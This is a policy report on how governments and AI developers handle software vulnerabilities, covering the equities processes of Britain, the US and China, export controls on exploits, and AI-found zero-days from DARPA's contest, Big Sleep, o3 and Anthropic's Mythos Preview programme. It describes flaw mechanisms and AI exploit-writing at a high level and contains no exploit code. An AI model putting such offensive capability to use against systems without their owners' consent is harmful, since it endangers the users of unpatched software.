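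Britain has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the state's surveillance powers. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes two visits to GCHQ and one Equity Board meeting that inspectors observed. They found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far it was assessing the aggregate risk. This gap is serious because each flaw may be worth keeping when considered alone, but the risk of rediscovery grows with the stock, and a single theft could expose them all. IPCO first inspected at GCHQ's invitation. The UK Government's *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* made the oversight a legal duty from 8 December 2022, though GCHQ still has no legal duty to disclose any particular flaw.

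The process could cover flaws found by a British government AI tester. IPCO says it covers flaws that analysts find at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government", but defines an "equity" as a flaw known to GCHQ. If a testing institute in another ministry reported a flaw directly to the software's maker, the flaw might therefore never enter the process. It probably would if the institute asked GCHQ for technical help. Flaws that partners have already reviewed and passed to Britain are exempt, much as in the United States.

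In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Companies that make or supply network products, a category that covers most hardware and software, must report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. This duty is in Article 7, which concerns vendors (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). Most fixes take far longer than two days, so the ministry will usually know of a flaw while it is still a zero-day.

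Accounts of China's rules disagree about whether independent researchers must also report flaws to the state. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes a duty on both companies and researchers, and The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) extends it to any flaw discovered within China. The regulations themselves are narrower, since Article 6, as extracted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" finders to tell the maker. Once a finder does so, the maker has two days to report the flaw to the ministry, so the state still receives it.

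The ministry has also put pressure on a company that found a flaw in software it had not made. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains the program. Reuters reported that a month later the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese AI company that found a flaw in foreign software would therefore have reason to inform the ministry, regardless of what Article 7 requires.

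Finders in China are also forbidden to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker, according to Binary Defense. A Chinese evaluator could thus report a Chrome flaw to Google but could not ask the American centre CERT/CC for help or share the flaw with a foreign testing institute.

| | United States: VEP | Britain: Equities Process | China: 2021 rules |
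|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Federal agencies and their contractors' government work | GCHQ and the officials who take part | Companies that supply products in China; finders face limits on publishing and sharing |
| What it requires | Review of new, secret flaws, with exceptions | Review of flaws known to GCHQ, with exceptions | Report to the industry ministry within two days |
| Must a private finder hand over a flaw? | No | No | The text puts the duty on makers, but the ministry has penalized a finder |
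| Who can keep the flaw secret for use | The board | GCHQ, usually with the NCSC's head as final judge | No published procedure |

The reports can reach China's intelligence services. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* reports Cary and Del Rosso's finding that the authorities share reported flaws with state-sponsored hackers, and the US commission concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Strategist cites a 2022 Microsoft report as a sign that China was probably stockpiling zero-days under the new rules. That evidence is weaker because a rise in China's use of zero-days after 2021 could have other causes, and it does not link any particular reported flaw to an attack. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists the duty to report within two days.

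Under these rules, an evaluator outside China that confidentially reports a flaw to a Chinese maker cannot assume that only the maker will read the report. This is a particular problem for shared open-source code, because a warning to every company that ships the code may reach the ministry before any of them has a patch.

### Whether to keep a flaw or disclose it

Officials who defend keeping flaws secret first argue that doing so is useful. Suspects and foreign targets encrypt their messages, and a flaw in the device lets investigators read them before encryption or after decryption. Gaudion notes that this is an alternative to forcing companies to build in a "backdoor", a deliberate weakness for the police. The flaw already exists, so the government does not need to add one to everybody's phone.

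Disclosure can also hurt users, because of the patch gap and because some old products will never get a fix. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two good reasons for keeping a flaw secret: this risk to users and an overriding intelligence need. He also called it naive to want every flaw disclosed. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws, and defenders would have less say in how those flaws were handled. That is a good reason to give defenders a vote, but it doesn't show how often they should be outvoted.

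The case for disclosure is that a patch protects everyone who installs it, while keeping a flaw secret helps a government only against selected targets. The case is stronger if others also have the flaw, but the 2017 studies disagreed widely about how often flaws are rediscovered. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people from the exploit trade and from government, and concluded that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone, because sellers are secretive and separate teams increasingly find the same bugs.

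The number of flaws the United States keeps secret is uncertain. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated that the NSA held dozens, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that many people imagined. He relied on official statements and leaked documents because outsiders cannot inspect the stock. The government has claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews, but for years it gave no totals.

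ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* later gave the only official count, of 39 flaws that the government disclosed through the VEP in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had kept the other 10 in earlier years. If the 90 per cent claim held for that year's new submissions, the board would have kept only about three, which would fit Healey's estimate. But ODNI did not publish the number kept, and that number would not include flaws under the partner exception. ODNI does not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers later patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

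The strongest evidence for disclosure is the theft of the NSA's tools. The agency had found a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network and kept it secret for several years, using it in an exploit called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. In May, attackers whom Western governments linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment. The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russia's NotPetya attack used the exploit again. Gaudion puts the combined damage in the billions of dollars. The US government has never officially admitted making EternalBlue, though Microsoft and others have traced it to the NSA.

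EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when these attacks came. The NSA warned Microsoft once the theft was evident, as Lawfare recounts, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak. WannaCry spread among machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Defenders of secrecy can fairly blame much of the damage on slow patching. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to update instead of two months, and many old machines would have been retired before the attacks.

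The theft also made the attackers' work much easier. With only the patch, they would have had to find the flaw and build a reliable exploit, but the Shadow Brokers gave them one that a well-funded agency had already refined. An equities review does little to reduce this danger, because it covers whether to disclose the flaw and sets no public standard for securing the exploit. British officials said in 2018 that they would almost certainly have disclosed a flaw like the one behind WannaCry. Outsiders cannot check this, although the NCSC did report BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could have used, to Microsoft in 2019.

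### Export controls on exploits

Export law, unlike the equities reviews, binds private companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States and Britain but not China, to control exports of arms and of goods with both civil and military uses. Its members keep a common list, and each enforces it through its own law. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Many working exploits fit the definition, which covers software that is designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections and that also takes data, alters data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

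The members controlled the systems specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical know-how) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A detailed explanation of how to build an exploit therefore needs a licence under these entries, while the exploit file may not need one. For an AI evaluator, the transcript of a successful run could be harder to export than the exploit. A system built around a general-purpose model to create exploits might be controlled, although the model itself is not specially designed for that purpose.

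This wording alarmed security researchers, who routinely send such explanations across borders to get flaws fixed. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or for responding to a cyber incident. They defined vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The exemption therefore depends on the recipient's role and the sender's purpose.

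The US Commerce Department issued new export rules in October 2021. They took effect in March 2022, and a final version followed that May. The rules include the Wassenaar exemption and a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. ACE does not cover countries under US embargo. With some exceptions, it also excludes government users in a long list of countries that raise security or weapons concerns, and private users in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. No one may use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will attack a system without its owner's permission.

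If a California developer's model writes a working exploit for a browser, the developer might send the browser's maker the exploit, a report on the flaw and the transcript of the run, but not the automated system that produced the exploit. If the maker is also American, nothing crosses a border, although US law can treat showing controlled know-how to a foreign employee as an export. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers the know-how in any case, because the maker is responsible for the fix.

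The exemption would also apply if the maker were in Germany or China. ACE normally excludes private Chinese companies but makes an exception for vulnerability disclosure, so even controlled software could be sent to a Chinese maker for that purpose. Chinese law would then require that maker to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. The VEP would not apply, because no US agency has the flaw.

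A month later, before the patch is ready, the developer sends the whole package to a government testing institute in London, which wants to test another company's model on the same browser. The institute will not fix the flaw or coordinate the fix, so the exemption for vulnerability disclosure probably does not apply. The developer can still rely on ACE because Britain is not on the restricted lists, provided the developer has no reason to think the institute will use the exploit on other people's systems. A written agreement limiting the exploit to testing would help establish this.

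That agreement should also deal with GCHQ. The British government has a zero-day, and if the institute shares it with the agency, officials may have to decide under the Equities Process whether to keep it secret. The exemption for flaws from partners may not apply, because it covers flaws that a partner has already put through a similar review, and a private developer has no such review. If officials kept the flaw for intelligence work, the software's maker would still have the developer's report and could release a patch. But if the developer knew in advance that the agency would use the exploit to break into computers, it could not have relied on ACE to send the exploit.

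Whether the developer needs a licence also depends on the destination. It would generally need one to export to a government institute in the United Arab Emirates, which would fall outside ACE, but a private laboratory there might qualify for the exception. Exports to either kind of recipient in China would normally need a licence. If the London institute later sends an improved exploit and its own analysis back to California, that is an export from Britain, and the institute has to check it against Britain's version of the Wassenaar list.

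## The first AI-found zero-days and the first developer policies, 2024 and 2025

Governments designed these reviews and export rules for flaws that people had found. In 2024, AI systems began to find a few zero-days too. At first, the people running these systems reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and waited for a fix, as they would with any other bug.

### Two flaws in SQLite, August to October 2024

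DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers planted flaws in copies of five real projects. Nearly 40 systems took part and together found 22 of the planted flaws. They also found a real bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. DARPA (2024) announced on 11 August that SQLite's developers had already received a report of the bug under the project's guidelines.

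Team Atlanta's system had found that bug, a null-pointer dereference, which usually does no more than crash a program. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the find prompted Google to look for a more serious flaw in SQLite. Google used Big Sleep, an agent built jointly by Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Attackers often exploit flaws similar to ones that have already been patched, so the team showed the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to find related, unfixed problems.

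Big Sleep, running on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found that one SQLite function mishandled the number −1. SQLite uses −1 as a special marker in a field that normally holds a column number. The function treated the marker as an ordinary column number, calculated a negative position and wrote outside a small block of memory. The team thought an attacker could probably exploit this. Big Sleep produced only a one-line database query that crashed a test build and an explanation of the cause.

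Google's researchers reported the flaw on 9 October 2024 and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, according to SC Media. The faulty code had not yet reached an official release, so users had nothing to install and there was no patch gap. Few disclosures go this well. The researchers also failed to find the flaw again with 150 hours of processor time on fuzzing, an older method that automatically tests software with junk input. Someone using the older tools was therefore unlikely to rediscover it quickly, though another team with a similar agent might have done better.

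### A Linux flaw found with o3, April 2025

The security researcher Sean Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel while testing OpenAI's new model o3 on a different flaw. He had found that flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes giving o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code 100 times. o3 found the known flaw in eight runs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three.

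Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but in the other outputs he noticed a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about. Two connections can share one session in ksmbd. If one logs off, the kernel frees a record that the other may still be using, and an attacker who timed this well might be able to run code inside the kernel. From the report, he also realised that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

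Heelan wrote the fix for the new flaw himself, and a kernel maintainer committed it on 25 April 2025 as *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff* (Heelan, 2025). OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April, so at most nine days passed between the find and the fix. The flaw received its public catalogue entry on 20 May, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), and Heelan published his account two days later.

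Users of older kernels waited much longer. On 27 November, Kalashnikov (2025) was still asking the maintainers to apply the fix to version 6.1, although the patch only deletes the same four lines. Users of that version had apparently gone without the fix for seven months, including six after Heelan publicly explained the flaw.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025

In the final of DARPA's contest, seven teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours and found 54 of 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also reported 18 real flaws. Working from the competition's full database, Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects (*SoK*, 2026). The organisers had expected such finds, since eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for zero-days.

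The organisers had also arranged for the real flaws to be reported. The security company Kudu Dynamics coordinated the disclosures with OSTIF, a non-profit that organises security audits of open-source projects, and the security firm ADALogics. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave only totals for the real flaws, with more information "pending disclosure completion". This caution was necessary because DARPA was about to publish the contest's other data, including its telemetry, and the teams had submitted an input that triggered each flaw they proved.

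Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the 18 flaws in DARPA's count. One case is too few to estimate a rate of rediscovery, but it occurred within a single contest.

The scoring rules made the results easier to hand over because a team earned up to six points for a patch and at most two for an input that triggered the flaw. The systems produced patches for 12 of the 25 real flaws, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Maintainers still had to check such patches carefully. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler patching agents on the planted flaws, human reviewers rejected 38 per cent of one agent's patches and 46 per cent of the other's, although all had passed the automatic checks.

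DARPA then paid the finalists to continue their work on real software. It offered up to $10,000 per project and tracked how the teams worked with maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

| Find | Found | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite crash, contest semifinal | By 11 August 2024 | By 11 August 2024 | DARPA gave no date |
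| SQLite memory flaw, Big Sleep | By 9 October 2024 | 9 October 2024 | 9 October 2024, before release |
| Linux file-sharing flaw, o3 | 16 to 25 April 2025 | By 25 April 2025 | 25 April 2025; a fix for version 6.1 was still pending on 27 November |
| 18 to 25 real flaws, contest final | By 8 August 2025 | In progress on 8 August 2025 | DARPA gave no dates for individual flaws |

### Why most tests used known flaws

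Most capability tests of the period did not look for zero-days. Many were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a purpose-built system and retrieves a hidden string. Others used planted flaws or n-days. Evaluators said they chose these designs for measurement reasons, but the designs also spared them most of the work of disclosure.

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of their flaws by hand, basing them on old n-days, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Google's team measured its progress on small programs with known flaws because Big Sleep was still a research project. Heelan picked a flaw that was hard to find but that he could explain to a colleague in ten minutes. OpenAI tested Aardvark, its agent for finding and fixing flaws, on code with known and planted flaws. It had to know how many flaws there were to calculate the share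 that Aardvark found, which it reported as 92 per cent (OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*).

None of these four gave disclosure or safety as the reason for their choice of targets, so that choice is weak evidence that reporting duties deterred anyone from testing real software. Capture-the-flag tests are also attractive because the grader only has to compare two strings.

Tests that used known flaws sometimes turned up zero-days too. Heelan and the contest's organisers each placed a known flaw in a large body of real code, and the models found other flaws in the surrounding code.

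The contest's organisers also used a few real zero-days as test questions. Some had turned up while they were preparing the challenges, and others came from automated testing whose results nobody had reported. This creates a conflict of interest for any evaluator, because reporting the flaw leads to a public fix that reveals the answer. The evaluator therefore has a reason to delay reporting until the test is over, which leaves users exposed.

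### OpenAI's disclosure policy, clause by clause

Google could handle Big Sleep's finds under Project Zero's existing rules, but OpenAI had to write its own. In March 2025, OpenAI announced that it had found flaws in open-source software and would report them (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). On 9 June, it introduced a policy for flaws in other people's software and said its systems had already found zero-days (OpenAI, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025).

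The fullest version is OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dated 22 September. It was still on the company's website in July 2026, and no later version appears to have replaced it. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI set out a separate five-stage plan in October 2026 in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

The policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds in open-source and commercial software through automated or manual review, or while using the software. Its list of methods does not mention capability tests of models. The list does include "evaluations", but these are checks of outside software that OpenAI uses in its own operations. A zero-day found in a capability test would have to be covered under "other methods as appropriate".

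Under OpenAI's policy, the company validates each finding, and a security engineer reviews the report before it is sent. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. This protects maintainers from a flood of false reports, which was a real danger in 2025. That year, Heelan put o3's ratio of real to false reports at about one to fifty. But the policy sets no time limit for the review, so maintainers may not learn of a flaw for weeks if the engineers have a long queue.

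OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own procedure for reporting a flaw. It prefers a security email address or a private report on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, and avoids public bug trackers. The company also checks whether it uses the affected product and, if so, brings in its own teams, so it can start protecting its systems before other users know of the flaw. Finders normally have this advantage, but it lasts longer if the fix has no deadline.

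Many software makers pay bug bounties for reports of flaws, but OpenAI "generally will not participate" in these programmes. It gives no reason. The profit could be considerable, since DARPA put the average cost of a successful task in its contest at about $152, while bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that turns down bounties has less reason to flood makers with reports. It also avoids programme rules that might restrict what it can publish.

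**Publication.** OpenAI commits to no strict timeline and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It may publish without consent if:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw;
- contacting the maker may be futile;
- the maker is unlikely to act, or has not acted with "appropriate diligence";
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
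- the law requires it.

OpenAI also allows itself further exceptions, for instance when it disagrees with the maker about how severe a flaw is. A copy of the policy dated 9 August listed only consent, active exploitation and essential protection as the main grounds for publishing, with a maker's silence as a possible exception. The September version gives the company much more freedom to publish.

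The September version also added a clause on sharing a flaw without the maker's consent. In "certain circumstances", which it does not define, OpenAI may inform bodies in the United States or abroad that collect and distribute information about flaws, "in addition to, or instead of" the maker. It gives CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, as an example. This is useful if a maker doesn't respond to reports. But a government body that learns of an unpatched flaw may have to consider an equities review, and under this wording the maker might not know that the government has the flaw.

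OpenAI can change the policy or depart from it, and since September its text has included a statement that nobody may rely on it. The policy therefore doesn't guarantee makers unlimited time or assure users that OpenAI will eventually publish.

### The dispute over open-ended timelines

OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended in its June 2025 announcement, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI releases 'Aardvark' security and patching model* said the company abandoned strict timelines in September. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which makers would need longer to fix properly. When it introduced Aardvark in October, it added that rigid deadlines "can pressure developers".

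The number of reports is the best argument for this approach. Ninety days may be enough to fix one flaw but not 200 that reach a few volunteers in the same week. If the finder publishes on day 90 regardless, the volunteers have to choose which users to leave exposed, and they may rush out poor fixes. The flaws that Big Sleep and Heelan found were both fixed quickly without pressure from a deadline. Those were favourable cases, however, because SQLite's developers received a single well-explained report and Heelan supplied the patch.

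The objection is that a software maker with no deadline has little reason to hurry. depthfirst's *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a 90-day limit modelled on Google's, partly to keep pressure on makers to fix bugs. Google's experience before 2014 supports this objection. The bugs OpenAI reports might go unfixed even longer than Google's did then, because busy makers can now handle reports with deadlines first, as some did with Project Zero's.

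Delay also increases the risk that someone else will find the same flaw. At the rate derived from RAND's data, someone else would almost certainly find at least one of 100 secret flaws within a year. That rate predates AI models that could search for flaws, so it may be too low. Anthropic later moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, cutting its 90-day disclosure limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)).

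Finders don't have to give up deadlines altogether to deal with the large volume of reports. They could send reports in batches, starting with the most dangerous, or start the deadline period only when a maintainer has the capacity to begin. OpenAI already concedes in its "appropriate diligence" clause that some makers need pressure, but the clause gives no number of days, so a maker cannot tell when its time has run out.

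### Exploits left over from capability tests

OpenAI's policy covers how flaws are reported and has almost no rules on custody. It restricts access to the mailing list used for disclosures, but has no rules on where staff may store an exploit, who may run it or when they must delete it. It also doesn't mention transcripts or saved virtual machines. OpenAI may have internal rules for all of this, but a software maker that receives a report has no public commitment to cite.

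The policy also doesn't settle whether each affected vendor should receive a whole exploit chain or only the part that involves its own product. If a test produced a chain through Chrome and Windows, Google might need all of it to understand how dangerous its flaw is, but would then hold a working attack on Microsoft's customers. If Google fixed its flaw first and agreed to publication, OpenAI would also have to decide whether the details would help someone rebuild the chain using Microsoft's unpatched flaw.

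The policy also does not cover finds like Heelan's, because it applies to flaws that OpenAI discovers and Heelan was an outside user who reached o3 over the internet. OpenAI's servers generated a description of an unpatched kernel flaw before Heelan had read it, but the policy did not require the company to notice the flaw, report it or protect the text. If Heelan had ignored that output along with the false alarms, the kernel's maintainers would not have learned of the flaw until someone else found it.

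These omissions had limited consequences in 2025 because anyone who obtained the findings would still have had to build the attack. The contest asked for inputs that triggered a flaw, Big Sleep produced a crash, and Heelan published an explanation without an exploit.

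## Claude Mythos Preview and the reporting of thousands of flaws, 2026

AI systems found zero-days a few at a time in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Anthropic began reporting thousands of flaws, and its newest model could also write exploits for some of them. The disclosure programme grew out of an attempt to build a harder capability test.

### The Firefox test

In late 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 came close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement test in which the next model, Opus 4.6, had to reproduce old flaws in Mozilla's browser, Firefox. It succeeded so often that the researchers wondered whether some of the flaws had been in its training data. They then gave it the current version of Firefox, where any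 flaw it found would be new.

After twenty minutes the model reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the error and filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker, with a patch the model had written. By then the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and, after seeing a few more confirmed reports, encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security.

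Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. Published accounts of the results differ because they count different things. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, including 22 security flaws, 14 of which it rated high-severity. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning that the bugs were real, though only about one in five was a security flaw.

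The exploit counts are also easy to misread. Ben Asher and colleagues required Opus 4.6's two exploits to read and write a file on the target machine, and both worked only because the researchers had removed Firefox's sandbox. All the attempts together cost about $4,000. Mythos Preview's 181 successes in the later rerun are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws. They attacked only the JavaScript engine, through flaws that Mozilla had already patched.

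Mozilla then built its own system in which the models could write and run test cases to check suspected flaws. It used Opus 4.6 first and then an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

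Anthropic says that 271 is over ten times the number from Opus 4.6. The better model may not account for all of the increase, since Mozilla also credits its own improved methods. Anyone counting entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, would miss most of the increase, because Mozilla grouped all the bugs it found internally for Firefox 150 into three entries.

Mozilla's engineers rate a flaw by the kind of crash it causes and assume that an attacker with enough effort could exploit it, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that anyone has an exploit. They generally don't build exploits themselves, which leaves more time for fixing flaws and fewer dangerous files to guard. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. In May it made twelve of the new reports public early because it wanted other projects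 to take the models seriously.

### The restricted release in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access under a programme called Project Glasswing so they could search their own products for flaws first. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first to join, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), and about 50 organizations had joined by late May. Cheng and colleagues name the model's skill at developing exploits as a primary reason for the restriction. They worried most about its ability to combine the parts of an attack into a complete chain. On the day of the announcement, more than 99 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched.

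A partner that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without reporting it to anyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, a figure outsiders can't check. Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs with fewer false positives than its team would expect from human testers. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reported Cloudflare's warning that the model still raised many false alarms, especially in the older programming languages C and C++. The two accounts could both be true, since human testers raise false alarms too.

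Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Because it had not made the software, it had to report each flaw to the people who could fix it.

### From candidate to publication

Suppose Mythos Preview is searching an open-source image library. The model first rates the library's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain a flaw. Separate copies then each take one file, starting with the most promising, and work in an isolated environment without internet access. One copy reads the code, identifies a possible memory error, runs the program to test for it, and writes a report with a proof of concept, giving Anthropic a candidate flaw.

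Another copy of the model then checks whether the reported flaw is "real and interesting", which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody. This check works best on memory errors, because AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, detects them reliably when the program runs. The model may wrongly reject some serious flaws, and Anthropic's dashboard has no figure for those.

One of six outside security firms must then reproduce the candidate flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. This review is slow, and Anthropic sends the flaws that appear most severe first.

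Claude's severity ratings therefore determine which flaws people look at, and they have become less reliable as the programme has grown. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had given exactly the same rating as Claude in 89 per cent of 198 cases. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and agreed about the severity of only 62 per cent. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3 per cent. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because if Anthropic sends the highest-rated flaws first, the reviewed group will contain many that Claude overrated and few that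 it underrated.

Maintainers may not hear of a confirmed flaw for a long time. By 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic may have reported some of them directly. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they have lacked the capacity to report. In May, 827 of these were of high or critical severity. They are the most worrying part of the backlog, because Anthropic knows that the flaws are real, the maintainers can't start on a fix, and no disclosure deadline is running.

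Most reports now go straight to maintainers without being checked by the contracted firms. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that contractors were checking every report by hand before it was sent, and promised to announce any change to the process in advance. By 22 May, 1,129 of 1,596 reports had been sent without this check, which Anthropic said maintainers had requested. By November, 3,225 of 5,087 had been sent unchecked, and Anthropic described maintainers' requests as only one of the reasons. Direct reports reach maintainers sooner but may contain false positives, so maintainers have to check them. Mozilla has the staff to do this, but many open-source projects don't.

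The 90-day period begins once the image library's maintainer has the report. Anthropic later announced shorter limits. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, although that figure presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched.

Some reports come too late to be of use. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases were harmless, but Anthropic's records can't show how many of the other flaws an attacker has found.

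Before Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, which is the last step, it posts a hash of the finding in a public ledger. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and nobody can recover the document from it. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text is the same. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the document includes the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a hash of the proof of concept. The ledger names the project only when the disclosure window closes. The method prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the flaw was real.

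Anthropic was slow to update the ledger. In June, Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without appearing, and that the ledger had not changed in the nearly three weeks since the launch. He also thought the policy was contradictory, since Anthropic promised details at 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first, but elsewhere in the policy told finders to wait 45 days after a patch. Anthropic could satisfy both clauses by publishing a short notice first and the full technical details later, but a maintainer would have had to guess that it intended this.

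### What the patched share measures

Anthropic published its first totals on 22 May. The table compares them with those of 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
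| True-positive rate | 90.6% of 1,752 reviewed | 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed |

The May true-positive rate covers only flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

In November, 629 of 5,087 reported flaws were counted as patched, or about 12 per cent. This understates how well maintainers respond to valid reports, because some reports had only just arrived, and others were false alarms or described flaws that the maintainer had good reason to leave alone. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by searching the code with Claude.

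But recent reports can't explain all of the shortfall. The 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all more than 160 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, which is very unlikely, only 39 per cent of them would have had a known patch. Makers fixed about 85 per cent of the flaws in Project Zero's reports within 90 days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports, because Project Zero sends far fewer reports, many of them to large companies with paid security teams. Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated one another and stopped counting the duplicates, so the May total was probably too high.

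In other ways, the 12 per cent figure overstates how much has been fixed. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix, whether or not users have installed it. The count includes any patch that arrived after Anthropic's report, even if someone else's report prompted it. The percentage also leaves out flaws that Anthropic has yet to report. Of all 37,966 candidates, 1.7 per cent have been patched.

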